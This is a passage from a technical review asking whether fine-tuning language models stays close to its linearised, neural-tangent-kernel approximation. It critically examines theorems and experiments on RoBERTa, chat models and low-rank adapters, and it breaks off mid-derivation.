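In practice, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues use a modified penalty that switches off wherever moving further from θ0 still lowers the loss. With very small steps, the penalty stays off while the weights move away from θ0, so the bound for a run that moves steadily outwards returns to 2LEt. Their experiments apply the rule to each trainable parameter separately and train on small batches, so the penalty still acts some of the time.

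Their main theorem bounds the gap between the fine-tuned network and a linearised model trained separately:

gap ≤ 2L²E · (4L′E/λ + 1) · (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

The term 4L′E/λ accounts for the change in the kernel, and a strong penalty makes this term small. The 1 arises because, in the proof, the network trains with the penalty and the linearised model trains without it.

A network with a single weight, f = θ, shows the effect. The weight starts at 0 and the target is 1. This network is exactly linear, so its linearisation gap should be zero. But the penalised network stops at 0.5 when λ = 2 and at 0.1 when λ = 18, while the unpenalised linearised model reaches 1 in both cases, so the gap is 0.5 and then 0.9. The network has no curvature, so the gap comes entirely from the penalty and grows with it.

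For the same reason, the bound grows with training time however strong the penalty is. As λ increases, the bound approaches 2L²Et. Neither model's error ever exceeds E, so the true gap is at most 2E, and the theorem gives no information beyond t = 1/L² + 1/λ at the latest. Under this loss, the fastest mode of the kernel decays at a rate of at most 2L². With a strong penalty, the bound therefore stops being informative at about the time the fastest mode has been learned, when the slow modes have hardly changed.

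The bound on weight movement gives a better guarantee. By Taylor's theorem, the gap between the fine-tuned model and the linearised model at the same weights is at most ½L′w², which is at most 2L′L²E²/λ² however long training runs. This bound falls as 1/λ², but a stronger penalty also limits how much the model can learn, because the outputs can change by at most 2L²E/λ. Correcting the whole initial error therefore requires λ to be no larger than 2L². At that value the bound on the gap is E · ½(L′E/L²), and L′E/L² is the criterion κ again, with L and L′ in place of the sizes of the derivatives. So a strong enough penalty can keep any smooth model nearly linear, but if the model must also fit its data, this guarantee is useful only when κ is already small.

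No one can yet compute these bounds for a real language model. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues report estimates of a Lipschitz constant for RoBERTa-base that barely change with distance from θ0, but they computed them by comparing outputs on different inputs, while the theorems need the sensitivity of the outputs to the weights. Their proofs also assume squared loss and plain gradient descent, and they say the analysis covers only fine-tuning with the penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning may also stay close to θ0, as they suspect, but their theorems do not show this.

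### Stopping early

One restraint on ordinary fine-tuning is that it is short, typically two to five passes over the data. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) uses the kernel account to explain why so little training is enough.

They study a transformer that outputs a single number and trains by gradient descent on squared error. A lazy network learns the weak modes last, and because the labels are noisy, prolonged training on those modes mostly fits noise. The best stopping time depends on the kernel's eigenvalues, the noise level and the distance between the pretrained function and the target. Kernel drift also accumulates with each step, which is another reason to stop. In the linearised model, early stopping has roughly the same effect as a penalty on squared distance from θ0, so it acts similarly to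 the explicit penalty of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues.

Sun and Raskutti prove that the fine-tuned network equals its linearisation at θ0 plus an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. They also prove that, with N fine-tuning examples and the best stopping time, the squared distance from the target function is at most of order N^(−1/2). If the k-th kernel eigenvalue falls at least as fast as k^(−2β), with β above ½, the expected rate improves to N^(−2β/(2β+1)), so a task with a steeper spectrum should need fewer examples. In a small test on GPT-Neo, an open language model, the ranking of tasks by estimated β matched the ranking by performance.

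These results hold only for networks wider than an unspecified threshold and for learning rates inversely proportional to the width. The theory also assumes that the kernel functions at the fine-tuning inputs can exactly express the difference between the pretrained function and the target. But it does not require a natural task, and the pretrained model's average error per example can stay the same size as the network gets wider.

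The theory replaces naturalness with an assumption about pretraining. Pretraining starts from random Gaussian weights, and the first step of the proof shows that the pretrained weights end up within a distance of order 1/√n of this starting point, where n is the width. The fine-tuned weights then also lie close to the random ones, where established results show that the kernel is nearly constant. Pretraining is itself lazy in this theory, so the kernel at θ0 is almost the same as the kernel at random weights. The objection from transfer therefore applies in full, because pretraining has supplied a better starting function but no new features.

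The two width theorems therefore don't cover the ordinary case, in which a language model has learned features in pretraining and still makes substantial errors on the fine-tuning data. Malladi and colleagues allow pretraining to learn features but require the remaining error to vanish, while Sun and Raskutti allow a substantial error but require pretraining to have learned no features. Fine-tuning such a model can still be lazy, like the two-weight run from 100 to 101, if earlier training has made the outputs sensitive enough to the weights. Whether pretraining does this for a language model, in the directions a new task needs, has to be measured.

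## What do measurements on language models show?

Three research groups have measured how close language model fine-tuning is to linear. Malladi and colleagues ran the broadest checks, on a mid-sized model with very small training sets. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues compared outputs for low-rank adapters trained with a penalty, and Wang and colleagues tracked the kernel's direction in two much larger chat models.

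### Fourteen tasks with a few dozen examples

Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 14 classification tasks. In eight of them, the model classifies a single sentence, for example as a positive or negative review. In the other six, it classifies a pair, for example by whether one sentence implies the other. For each task they drew five random training sets with 16 examples per class and five with 64, so the sets ranged from 32 to 384 examples. They trained all the weights, using either plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Adam, and for each training set chose the learning rate and batch size that scored best on separate validation examples.

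The training sets were tiny, but each run made 64 to 256 passes over the data. The number of steps was 32 times the number of training examples, and each step used two to eight examples. The best checkpoint was kept, and the earliest one available came after eight passes. So if these runs stayed linear, short training is not the obvious reason.

They counted the kernel as solving a task if kernel regression reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned network's score. By their count, the kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and fine-tuning on eight of those 12 also passed the linearisation and kernel-drift checks. The table gives some of the scores for SGD, with the fine-tuned network first and the kernel second. MRPC uses F1, which combines precision and recall, and the other tasks use accuracy.

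| Task | 16 per class | 64 per class | 512 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 89.0 / 88.3 | 89.7 / 89.2 | 92.0 / 91.0 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 88.5 / 88.6 | 92.9 / 91.4 | 95.4 / 93.5 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 73.9 / 73.4 | 82.8 / 79.2 | 89.2 / 80.7 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question) | 62.1 / 60.1 | 72.8 / 67.3 | 81.9 / 76.1 |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another) | 59.2 / 53.0 | 68.7 / 60.4 | 78.4 / 67.4 |
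| TREC (type of question) | 80.3 / 56.0 | 93.2 / 77.8 | 97.2 / 88.2 |

The count of 12 is uncertain, because the same paper also reports that the kernel comes within 10% of fine-tuning on ten tasks and names four tasks as failures. On the average SGD scores, three tasks fall below the 90% line at both sizes: TREC, MNLI and the similar SNLI.

The 90% threshold is also easy to reach when the pretrained model already does well, or when fine-tuning achieves little. On CR, a set of customer reviews, RoBERTa-base scores 86.2 before fine-tuning, which is already above the threshold of 84.0 (90% of the fine-tuned score of 93.3). On RTE, another implication task, fine-tuning on 16 examples per class raises the score only from 53.1 to 60.0, so the threshold is 54.0, less than one point above the pretrained score. The kernel scored far above the threshold on both tasks (93.2 and 60.0), so this does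 not overturn the result, but "solves the task" means little without the pretrained score.

Averaged over the 13 tasks other than TREC, the kernel falls further behind fine-tuning as training data grows: by 2.3 points with 16 examples per class, 3.1 with 64 and 4.1 with 512. On MRPC the shortfall grows from half a point to 8.5, while on TREC it shrinks from 24.3 points to 9.0. Plausibly, 32 examples are too few for changes in the features to improve the score, so a fixed kernel loses nothing. At 512 per class, though, Malladi and colleagues used three training sets instead of five, trained only with SGD and compared only scores, without measuring the linearisation gap or kernel drift. The widening shortfall is therefore only a hint that larger runs are less lazy.

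### Do the outputs and the kernel agree?

The linearisation check measures how much of the accuracy gain the linearised model recovers at the fine-tuned weights. The table gives average accuracies for Adam with 16 examples per class, next to the average relative change in the kernel's entries. SST-5 is SST-2 with five grades of sentiment instead of two.

| Task | Pretrained | Linearised | Fine-tuned | Share of gain recovered | Kernel change |
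|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.0 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 91% | 0.45 |
| SST-5 | 32.6 | 41.8 | 45.4 | 72% | 0.61 |
| MNLI | 48.1 | 43.6 | 56.8 | none | 0.52 |
| SNLI | 49.8 | 47.2 | 64.6 | none | 0.68 |

On the sentiment tasks, the linearised model recovers most of the accuracy gain from fine-tuning. On MNLI and SNLI, it is less accurate than the model before training, so the weight changes improve accuracy only through the curvature that the linearisation leaves out. With 64 examples per class, it recovers 35% of the gain on MNLI and 26% on SNLI, still below the 50% threshold.

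The kernel column does not separate the two groups, since the kernel changed less on MNLI than on SST-5. All four values are well under the threshold of 2.0, so by this check alone all four runs would count as lazy.

One reason is the choice of kernel. For Adam, Malladi and colleagues measured drift in the symmetric SignGD kernel, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and so would not change if every gradient tripled in size. In the two-weight network whose output goes from 0.01 to 1.01, both gradient entries stay positive, so the sign kernel equals 2 at the start and at the end, although the ordinary kernel grows to 101 times its initial value. The drift check therefore can't detect growth in the gradients in the Adam runs, and the finding of kernel behaviour depends mostly on the linearisation check. On TREC with 64 examples per class, the SignGD kernel changed by 1.38 during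 Adam training, while the ordinary kernel changed by 9.63 during SGD training, though with a very large spread across the five training sets.

The ordinary kernel also changes noticeably on tasks that count as lazy. Under SGD, going from 16 to 64 examples per class raised the average change in a kernel entry, relative to its original size, from 39% to 66% on SST-2, from 60% to 104% on Subj, and from 65% to 141% on MRPC. None of these runs is lazy in the sense of infinite-width theory, where the kernel stays constant, but a linearised model can still predict the output fairly well. In the two-weight network, it accounts for 78% of the change in output when the kernel grows by 141%.

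For Adam, the comparison also depends on how well SignGD approximates it. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned with SignGD and got similar accuracy, somewhat higher on most of the sentence-pair tasks (for example, 62.1 against 56.8 on MNLI with 16 examples per class). This supports the approximation, at least for final scores. The kernel regression derived from it is less reliable. On TREC, the asymmetric kernel, the one the theory supports, scored 22.7 with 16 examples per class and 21.0 with 64, while the symmetric kernel scored 58.1 and 82.0. The asymmetric kernel probably has a numerical problem, as Malladi and colleagues suspect, since its scores are below the pretrained model's 27.4 and did not improve with four times the data.

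### The tasks that did not stay linear

Five tasks consistently failed to show kernel behaviour: TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA, a set of short phrases that express an opinion. Malladi and colleagues put this down to prompts that do not turn the task into a natural fill-in-the-blank problem:

- On TREC the prompt is a blank followed by a colon and the question, and the model must fill in a word such as "Entity" or "Human".
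- On MNLI and SNLI the blank stands between the two sentences, and filling it with "Maybe" gives ungrammatical text.
- On QNLI the first sentence is often a question that has no yes-or-no answer, but the label words are "Yes" and "No".
- On MPQA the prompt adds "It was great" or "It was terrible" after fragments that are often only one or two words long.

These explanations are reasonable, but they came after the results. Malladi and colleagues tried other prompts on six tasks, but only one of those, QNLI, was among the five failures. An automatically chosen prompt lowered both scores on QNLI, to 58.7 for fine-tuning and 56.7 for the kernel. No experiment showed that fine-tuning on TREC or MNLI becomes linear with a better prompt.

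The results on implication tasks also don't fit the theory well. If fine-tuning is lazy because the pretrained model starts close to the target, it should be more linear on tasks where that model already does well. On MNLI and SNLI the pretrained model scores 48% and 50%, well above chance for three classes, yet the kernel does poorly and the linearised model fails. On QNLI and RTE it scores 51% and 53%, barely above chance for two classes, yet kernel regression comes close to fine-tuning. The linearised model was weak on these two tasks as well. On QNLI with 64 examples per class, it recovered 9 of the 23 points that fine-tuning gained. Malladi and colleagues call the behaviour on implication tasks "a deeper mystery" and do not resolve it.

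Malladi and colleagues attribute the failure on AG News, the topic-sorting task, to a different cause, the larger learning rate that the search selected for the Adam run, but they do not report a run at a small learning rate that would confirm this. Even under SGD, with 16 examples per class, the kernel changed by 3.52 on average, above the threshold, with a standard deviation of 4.44 across the five training sets. The same model with the same prompt could apparently be near-linear on one sample of 64 articles and far from linear on another.

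### What the prompt changes

To test the role of the prompt, Malladi and colleagues also fine-tuned in the older way, with a new output layer on top of the model. They first trained this layer alone, with the rest of the network frozen. This makes the kernel description more likely to hold than it would be with a random output layer, where the theory rules it out.

The kernel still did much worse without a prompt. With 64 examples per class on SST-2, fine-tuning with a new output layer scored 85.6 and the kernel 77.7, compared with 89.7 and 89.2 with a prompt. The gaps between fine-tuning and the kernel on MR (another set of film-review sentences), customer reviews and QNLI were 10 to 11 points, compared with at most 5.5 with a prompt. The largest gap without a prompt was 16 points on QQP, a task of spotting duplicate questions, but it is weak evidence because the kernel's scores there had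 a standard deviation of 19 points across the five training sets.

Another experiment kept the model's own scores for "great" and "terrible" but removed the words of the prompt, so that the model saw only the review and a blank. On SST-2 with 16 examples per class, accuracy after SGD fine-tuning barely moved, from 89.0 to 88.1, while the kernel's accuracy dropped from 88.3 to 78.3. The gradients at the pretrained weights θ0 were therefore much less useful without the prompt, and fine-tuning most likely had to change the features to stay nearly as accurate. The effect was smaller on the other two sentiment tasks (about 4 and 2 points). On RTE and QQP, the kernel did about as well as fine-tuning, but both scored close to chance.

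TREC is an exception. Its kernel did better with a new output layer than with the prompt at every training set size, for example 93.3 against 88.2 at 512 examples per class. This fits the view that the TREC prompt is a bad one, and it also means that adding a prompt does not automatically help.

These score comparisons show that a suitable prompt makes the pretrained gradients better features for the task, but they do not test whether the prompt also makes training linear.

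### Holding an adapter close to the pretrained point

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues instead tried to make fine-tuning linear. They trained rank-8 adapters on RoBERTa-base for up to ten passes over the data, using a variant of Adam and eight strengths of the penalty that pulls weights back towards θ0. They then compared the outputs with those of a linearised model that was trained separately and had its own final weights. The table shows results for five of the eight penalty strengths on SST-2 and on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

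| Penalty | Weight movement, CoLA | Gap, CoLA | Accuracy, CoLA | Gap, SST-2 | Accuracy, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 1.47 | 79.7 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.695 | 1.32 | 80.2 | 3.33 | 93.0 |
| 5 | 0.404 | 1.39 | 80.4 | 2.64 | 91.5 |
| 10 | 0.350 | 1.12 | 79.6 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.280 | 1.06 | 74.6 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

On CoLA, the strongest penalty cuts the weight movement by 71% but the gap by only 28%, and lowers accuracy by five points. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 5 brings the weights closer to θ0 but slightly widens the gap. On SST-2, the gap falls steadily as the penalty rises from 0.1 to 50, but the run without a penalty has a smaller gap than every run with a penalty of 2 or less. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues interpret the sweep as showing that stronger penalties keep fine-tuning closer to its linear approximation, which describes the results fairly well for the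 strongest penalties but poorly for the rest.

If curvature alone caused the gap, it should shrink much faster than this. For a smooth network, the difference between its output and its linearisation at the same weights falls roughly with the square of the distance, and the distance on CoLA fell by a factor of 3.4. The penalty is probably one reason the gap shrinks more slowly, because it drives the two models apart if the linearised model trains without it, as in the theorem. Using a single snapshot of training also adds noise, so the small reversals may mean nothing.

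The gap is also hard to interpret because Rahimi Afzal and colleagues do not report how much fine-tuning changed the outputs. A gap of 1.06 would be small if the outputs changed by 20 and large if they changed by 2. The paper does report the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another and is easier to interpret. On SST-2 it is 0.54 without the penalty and 0.32 with the strongest penalty. If these are averages per example in nats, the usual unit, 0.54 is about the divergence between a model that gives one answer a probability of 96% and a model that gives each of two answers 50%. A divergence of 0.32 corresponds to 87 or 88% instead of 96%. On CoLA the divergence falls from 0.21 to 0.11, which corresponds to a fall from about 81% to 73%. By this measure, the network and its linear counterpart make clearly different predictions on SST-2 at every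 penalty strength.

The other evidence for the title *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* comes from the kernel's eigenvalues. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed the kernel's condition number at θ0, which is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest after adding 0.0001 to both. They compared it with performance after training on CoLA, SST-2, Yelp customer reviews and IMDb film reviews. CoLA had the highest condition number and the lowest accuracy for every choice of layers. But there are only four datasets, and they differ in many ways besides their kernels. Within one dataset, the condition number predicts almost nothing about accuracy. On Yelp it ranged from 39 to 4,167 depending on which layers and matrices they trained, while accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%. They argue that comparing condition numbers across these choices is unfair because the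 constant added to the eigenvalues should change with the number and kind of trained weights.

Their own theorem does not predict the correlation either. If Y is the vector of targets and σ the added constant, it places the training loss between

σ²‖Y‖² / (σ + λmax)² and σ²‖Y‖² / (σ + λmin)²

The smallest eigenvalue λmin is almost always close to zero, so the upper limit on the loss is about ‖Y‖², the loss of a model that outputs zero for every input. The condition number then depends almost entirely on the largest eigenvalue λmax, and a larger λmax reduces the lower limit. A high condition number therefore allows a smaller loss, but the experiments found larger losses. The correlation may be real and useful for spotting hard tasks in advance, but it does not show that fine-tuning was linear.

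So the title overstates what the paper establishes. The experiments show that a strong penalty can make an adapter behave somewhat more linearly, with some loss of accuracy. They do not show that ordinary fine-tuning is linear, a question Rahimi Afzal and colleagues explicitly leave to future work. The unpenalised SST-2 run, with a divergence of 0.54, is if anything evidence that it is not.

This result is compatible with that of Malladi and colleagues, whose linearised model recovered over 90% of the gain on the same task. The two experiments used the same model and source of sentences but differed in most other ways. Malladi and colleagues trained all the weights, with a prompt, on at most 128 SST-2 examples in the runs they linearised, and compared accuracies. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues trained an adapter and compared probabilities. A linearised model can get nearly all the same reviews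 right as the fine-tuned model while being far more or less confident about them.

### Chat models with eight billion weights

Wang and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which generate text and have about 64 times as many weights as RoBERTa-base, so they are closer to the models that developers now fine-tune. They trained low-rank adapters on instructions for judging the sentiment of financial text, and compared the empirical NTK during training with the kernel at the start. The kernel's size changed, but its cosine similarity to the initial kernel stayed above 0.99. They call this NTK-like behaviour and conclude that fine-tuning mainly amplifies directions the model already had, and that the model learns few new ones.

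They also describe their result as the first empirical evidence of stable kernel behaviour in the fine-tuning of large language models. This evidence differs in kind from the earlier measurements on RoBERTa, where the average kernel entry often changed by half its size or more, because the cosine ignores the kernel's overall size. Even with a cosine of 0.99, the weak modes can change a lot.

The choice of data can make this problem worse. Training examples for a single task share a format and often most of their wording, so their gradients are likely to have a large component in common. Suppose 100 examples each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.9 with every other example. If training lowers the 0.9 to 0.5, the cosine between the old and new kernels is still 0.996, but 99 of the 100 modes, which capture the differences between examples, now learn five times faster. A cosine above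 0.99 on one narrow task could therefore occur whether or not those modes had changed. A useful control would be the cosine between the kernels of two unrelated models on the same inputs, which would show how high the cosine can be when the models share only the data.

The method's practical success gives some indirect support. Wang and colleagues used the kernel to choose training data for medicine, finance, law and psychology, starting from about 1,000 examples per domain. They narrowed a general collection of 1.8 million examples by similarity of meaning, then picked the 9,000 with the highest average kernel value to the domain examples. Fine-tuning on the combined set raised the average score by 8.7 points for Llama and 5.1 for Qwen, compared with 0.8 and 0.9 from the domain examples alone. Kernel selection also did better than random selection and LESS, an existing gradient-based method.

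This shows that gradients near the start of fine-tuning carry information about which examples will help later. A lazy run would produce this result, but a feature-learning run might too, and the same is true of a good kernel regression score. The initial kernel can rank candidates without predicting the outputs, as long as it is roughly right about which examples push the model in the same direction. Averaging over 1,000 domain examples also smooths out many errors.

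The published evidence for laziness in generative models of this size concerns the kernel's direction and the usefulness of its initial values. Both of the other studies used RoBERTa-base to compare outputs directly with a linearised model. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also tested two small generative models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, but only to relate the condition number to accuracy. Malladi and colleagues list as a limitation that they tested only few-shot classification with one fill-in-the-blank model, and say the main obstacle to going further is how much computation the kernel requires. Measuring the linearisation gap at the fine-tuned weights does not require computing the kernel.

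## Does a low-rank adapter keep fine-tuning in the kernel regime?

An adapter has few trainable weights, and it is tempting to conclude that training one must be close to linear. But an adapter adds a product, sBA, to the frozen matrix W, so there are two separate questions about linearity:

- **Linear in the weights.** The output may be linear in the weight change sBA. This depends on how curved the pretrained network is around W, as in full fine-tuning.
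- **Linear in the factors.** The output may be linear in A and B themselves. This can only hold approximately, because doubling both factors quadruples the weight change.

Gradient descent updates A and B, so an adapter run is lazy only if the output is nearly linear in both senses. Let G(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to the full matrix, taken at its current value W + sBA. By the chain rule, the gradient is sG(x)Aᵀ for B and sBᵀG(x) for A, so the adapter's empirical NTK is

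K(x, x′) = s² [⟨G(x)Aᵀ, G(x′)Aᵀ⟩ + ⟨BᵀG(x), BᵀG(x′)⟩]

In full fine-tuning, the kernel drifts only if G changes, but an adapter's kernel also drifts when A and B change, even if the output is linear in the weights.

### The argument that adapters preserve the kernel

Malladi and colleagues argue that if full fine-tuning with SGD shows kernel behaviour, then so does fine-tuning with an adapter, and the two kernels are nearly the same. They initialize the adapter's B matrix with random Gaussian entries and its A matrix at zero. Most other work does the reverse, but the same argument applies with A and B swapped.

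Because A is zero at the start, the gradient for B vanishes and only the second term of the kernel remains. That term depends on the inner product of BᵀG(x) and BᵀG(x′), the full gradients multiplied by the same random matrix. This multiplication is a random projection that compresses each column of the gradient from m numbers to r. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, random projections approximately preserve inner products when r is large enough. If the entries of B have variance 1/(s²r), the adapter's kernel equals the full kernel on average, with an error that shrinks as 1/√r.

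How large the rank must be depends on the number of examples N and the tolerated error ε, measured relative to the largest possible kernel entry. For a single layer, the probability that any entry is off by more than ε is at most

4N² · exp(−(ε² − ε³) r/4)

With 32 examples, a tolerance of 10% and a 95% chance of success, the bound requires a rank of about 5,000. RoBERTa-base is only 768 wide, so such an adapter would be larger than the matrix it replaces. At rank 8, a common choice, the bound exceeds 1 at every tolerance, so it guarantees nothing.

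The bound overstates the actual errors. At rank 8 the typical error in one layer is 35 to 50% of the product of the two gradients' lengths, but each layer has its own random matrix, so the errors partly cancel. With 24 equally important adapters, the typical combined error would be 7 to 10%. An error of that size could leave the strong modes of the kernel intact, but not the weak ones.

The formal argument also departs from practice in two ways. The proof that the kernel keeps its initial form fixes the zero-initialized factor at zero throughout training. Taken literally, this would leave the model unchanged, so the argument actually requires that this factor stay small relative to the randomly initialized one. And to show that adapter training is lazy, Malladi and colleagues let the rank grow in proportion to the width, while practical ranks are a tiny fraction of it. They consider the result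 meaningful only for SGD with a prompt, where full fine-tuning may already be lazy. It does not extend to Adam, because a random projection need not preserve a kernel built from the signs of gradient entries.

They tested the result by comparing scores on six tasks. The table shows four of them, with 64 examples per class.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | Adapter fine-tuning | Full kernel | Adapter kernel |
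|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.7 | 90.0 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| QNLI | 72.8 | 73.8 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| RTE | 68.9 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 63.5 |
| QQP | 69.2 | 68.3 | 66.4 | 63.9 |

Adapter and full fine-tuning score within about a point of each other on all four tasks. On the three tasks with sentence pairs, the fixed adapter kernel scores 4.4 to 7.8 points below fine-tuning, while the fixed full kernel scores 2.4 to 5.5 points below. Adapter training may therefore have gained something on those tasks by changing A and B. But the differences are about as large as the spread between training sets, and comparing scores is the weakest of the checks for laziness, so the table does not show whether the adapter keeps fine-tuning in the kernel regime.

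### An adapter with one weight in each factor

The smallest possible adapter shows when the factors leave the lazy regime. Suppose the frozen matrix is a single weight, the output is exactly linear in that weight, and g is the output's gradient with respect to it. An adapter with factors a and b and scaling constant s then changes the output by z = s·g·a·b. As is usual, a starts at a0 and b starts at zero.

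The kernel is s²g²(a² + b²), which starts at s²g²a0². As in the two-weight network, a² − b² stays constant during training, so a² = a0² + b² throughout. The kernel has therefore doubled when 2b² = a0², and at that point

z = s·g·a·b = (√3/2) · s·g·a0² ≈ 0.87 · s·g·a0²

More generally, changing the output by z multiplies the kernel by √(1 + (2z/(s·g·a0²))²). A run is lazy if the output change it needs is much smaller than s·g·a0², but not if it is much larger. The table shows three runs that have to raise the output by 1, with s·g = 1 and squared loss.

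| | a0 = 3 | a0 = 1 | a0 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, start and end | 9 → 9.2 | 1 → 2.2 | 0.01 → 2.0 |
| Share of the change that the linearised model captures at the final a and b | 99% | 79% | 10% |
| Time to halve the error | 0.077 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Time to halve the error with the kernel fixed | 0.077 | 0.69 | 69 |

In the run that starts from 0.1, the output has made less than 2% of its change after one unit of time and half of it after three, so a plateau is followed by a rapid rise. The network's output is exactly linear in the frozen weight, and all the non-linearity comes from the product ab. If the frozen weight had been trained directly, the error would have decayed exponentially with no plateau.

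A kernel cosine near 1, such as Wang and colleagues measured for adapters in two chat models, is compatible with all three runs.

The formula also shows how the usual settings act:

- **Adapter scale.** Doubling s doubles the output change that the adapter can make before its kernel doubles. It also makes the initial kernel four times larger, so at the same learning rate each early step changes the output four times as much.
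- **Initial size.** The threshold grows with the square of a0, so halving the starting size of the random factor cuts it to a quarter.
- **Rank.** With r pairs of factors, a0² becomes the sum of r squares. At a fixed s the threshold then grows in proportion to the rank. With the usual choice s = α/r, the rank cancels and only α and the variance of the random entries matter.

The last point holds only because this network has a single frozen weight. In a real layer, a random A responds to r directions of the layer's input, and the rank determines how much of the task-relevant input those directions capture.

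### Linear in the weights, non-linear in the factors

Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime Has No Spurious Local Minima*, assume that the output is linear in the weight change and ask how factoring that change affects training. They point out that the random-projection argument treats A as a nearly fixed source of random features. If both factors train, the loss is not convex in the factors, even though it is convex in the weight change. In the one-weight example, a = b = 0 is a saddle point, with one valley of solutions where a and b are both positive and another where both are negative.

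They show that if full fine-tuning under this assumption has a solution, it has one whose rank r satisfies r(r+1)/2 ≤ KN, where N is the number of examples and K is the number of outputs per example. They also show that if an adapter's rank satisfies r(r+1)/2 > KN, adding a tiny perturbation to the loss makes every local minimum global, so gradient descent ends at a global minimum if it converges.

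For 32 examples and one output, rank 8 is enough, whereas the random-projection bound gives 5,000. But the required rank grows with the number of outputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 words has 32,000 outputs for each word it predicts, so even one predicted word requires rank 253.

This result is about where training ends, not how long it takes or what path it follows. Gradient descent can spend most of its time near a saddle point without converging to it, as in the run from a0 = 0.1.

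Jang and colleagues also recall an older result about weight decay, which is common in adapter training and penalises the squared size of the trained weights. Weight decay on the two factors amounts to a penalty on the sum of the singular values of the weight change, which measure how strongly the change acts along each of its main directions. Full fine-tuning held near θ0 instead penalises the sum of their squares. If the singular values sum to 1, spreading the change evenly over ten directions rather than putting it all in one reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.1 but leaves the plain sum at 1. The two methods can therefore reach different solutions even if the output is exactly linear in the weights.

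#### Alignment before learning

A plateau like the one in the one-weight example also occurs with matrices. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA*, Xu, Min and colleagues (2025) study two pretrained weight matrices, W₂ and W₁, each with its own adapter. The product of the pretrained matrices exactly reproduces a pretraining target. The fine-tuning target differs from the pretraining target by one direction of strength σ. The two targets share their singular vectors, so the tasks are closely related.

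With a small random A, training begins near a saddle point and has two phases, alignment and local convergence. During alignment, the component of the factors in the required direction grows exponentially while the loss hardly changes. The growth rate is σ·σ_W, where σ_W is the strength of the other pretrained matrix along that direction. In the one-weight example, the corresponding rate is the required change in output times s·g. During local convergence, the loss then falls exponentially to a floor.

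The length of each phase grows only with the logarithm of 1/(initial size of A), so making the initial A ten times smaller adds a roughly fixed delay. A smaller initial A also gives better alignment and a lower final loss. Xu and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations with 10 × 10 target matrices and rank-4 adapters.

When two matrices are adapted, the output is slightly nonlinear in the weights because it includes the product of the two weight changes. But Xu and colleagues prove that if the pretrained matrices have different strengths along the required direction, the adapter that grows faster comes to dominate. The product of the two changes is then negligible, and the output depends on a single adapter's product BA. This makes the output close to linear in the weights, though it is far from linear in the factors B and A.

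A similar alignment appeared in an image classifier (ResNet-50) with an adapter on its last layer only. If the rest of the network is frozen, the classifier's raw outputs are exactly linear in the weight change. Alignment appeared within the first hundred steps, and smaller initial values of A led to lower training and evaluation losses. A large random factor makes an adapter lazier, so this result would count against laziness. However, all runs used Adam with a learning rate of 0.01, and Adam's steps on B do not depend on the size of A. The largest initial A was 40 times the smallest, so the first steps changed the outputs roughly 40 times as much in the runs with the largest A as in those with the smallest. Oscillation could therefore explain part of the difference in loss.

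#### How much the first gradient reveals

The direction an adapter has to find may be visible from the first step. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025), in *One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently*, analyse a model that is linear in both its input and its weights. The correct weights differ from the pretrained ones by an unknown low-rank matrix Δ. Full fine-tuning of this model is lazy by construction because its kernel never changes.

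The gradient of full fine-tuning at θ0 is, up to sign, Δ multiplied by the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x. If there are many inputs and they vary equally in all directions, that average is close to the identity matrix, so the first gradient is nearly Δ, up to sign. Zhang and colleagues prove that after one step of adapter training, B lies entirely within the main singular directions of this gradient and stays there. A starts random, and gradient descent gradually rotates it into the matching directions. The adapter therefore learns its own features while the features of the full model stay fixed.

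Zhang and colleagues design a better starting point for the adapter by setting both factors from the largest singular directions of the first full gradient. Fine-tuning then starts with part of the change already made, instead of at θ0. They prove that this start is close to the solution and that the remaining error shrinks exponentially. They report that the resulting method, LoRA-One, outperforms ordinary LoRA and its variants on several language benchmarks. The proof assumes well-behaved inputs and noise-free labels. If some input directions vary much more than others, the first gradient is a distorted estimate of Δ.

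#### When a better pretrained model slows the adapter

A model that starts close to its target needs only a small change, which is associated with lazy training under the criterion κ. But a good start can hurt an adapter's fine-tuning. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier, 2026) studies a model with a single vector of d weights. The target is a function of ω⋆·x, where ω⋆ is a unit vector. The pretrained weights are μω⋆, where μ is the strength of pretraining, between 0 and 1. A rank-1 adapter adds uω, where the number u starts near zero and the unit vector ω starts random.

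The case of a linear output is simple enough to work by hand. Let m = ω·ω⋆ be the overlap between the adapter's direction and the right one, which starts at about 1/√d. Near the start, with half the squared error as the loss, the two quantities follow

du/dt = (1 − μ)m − u,  dm/dt = (1 − μ)u

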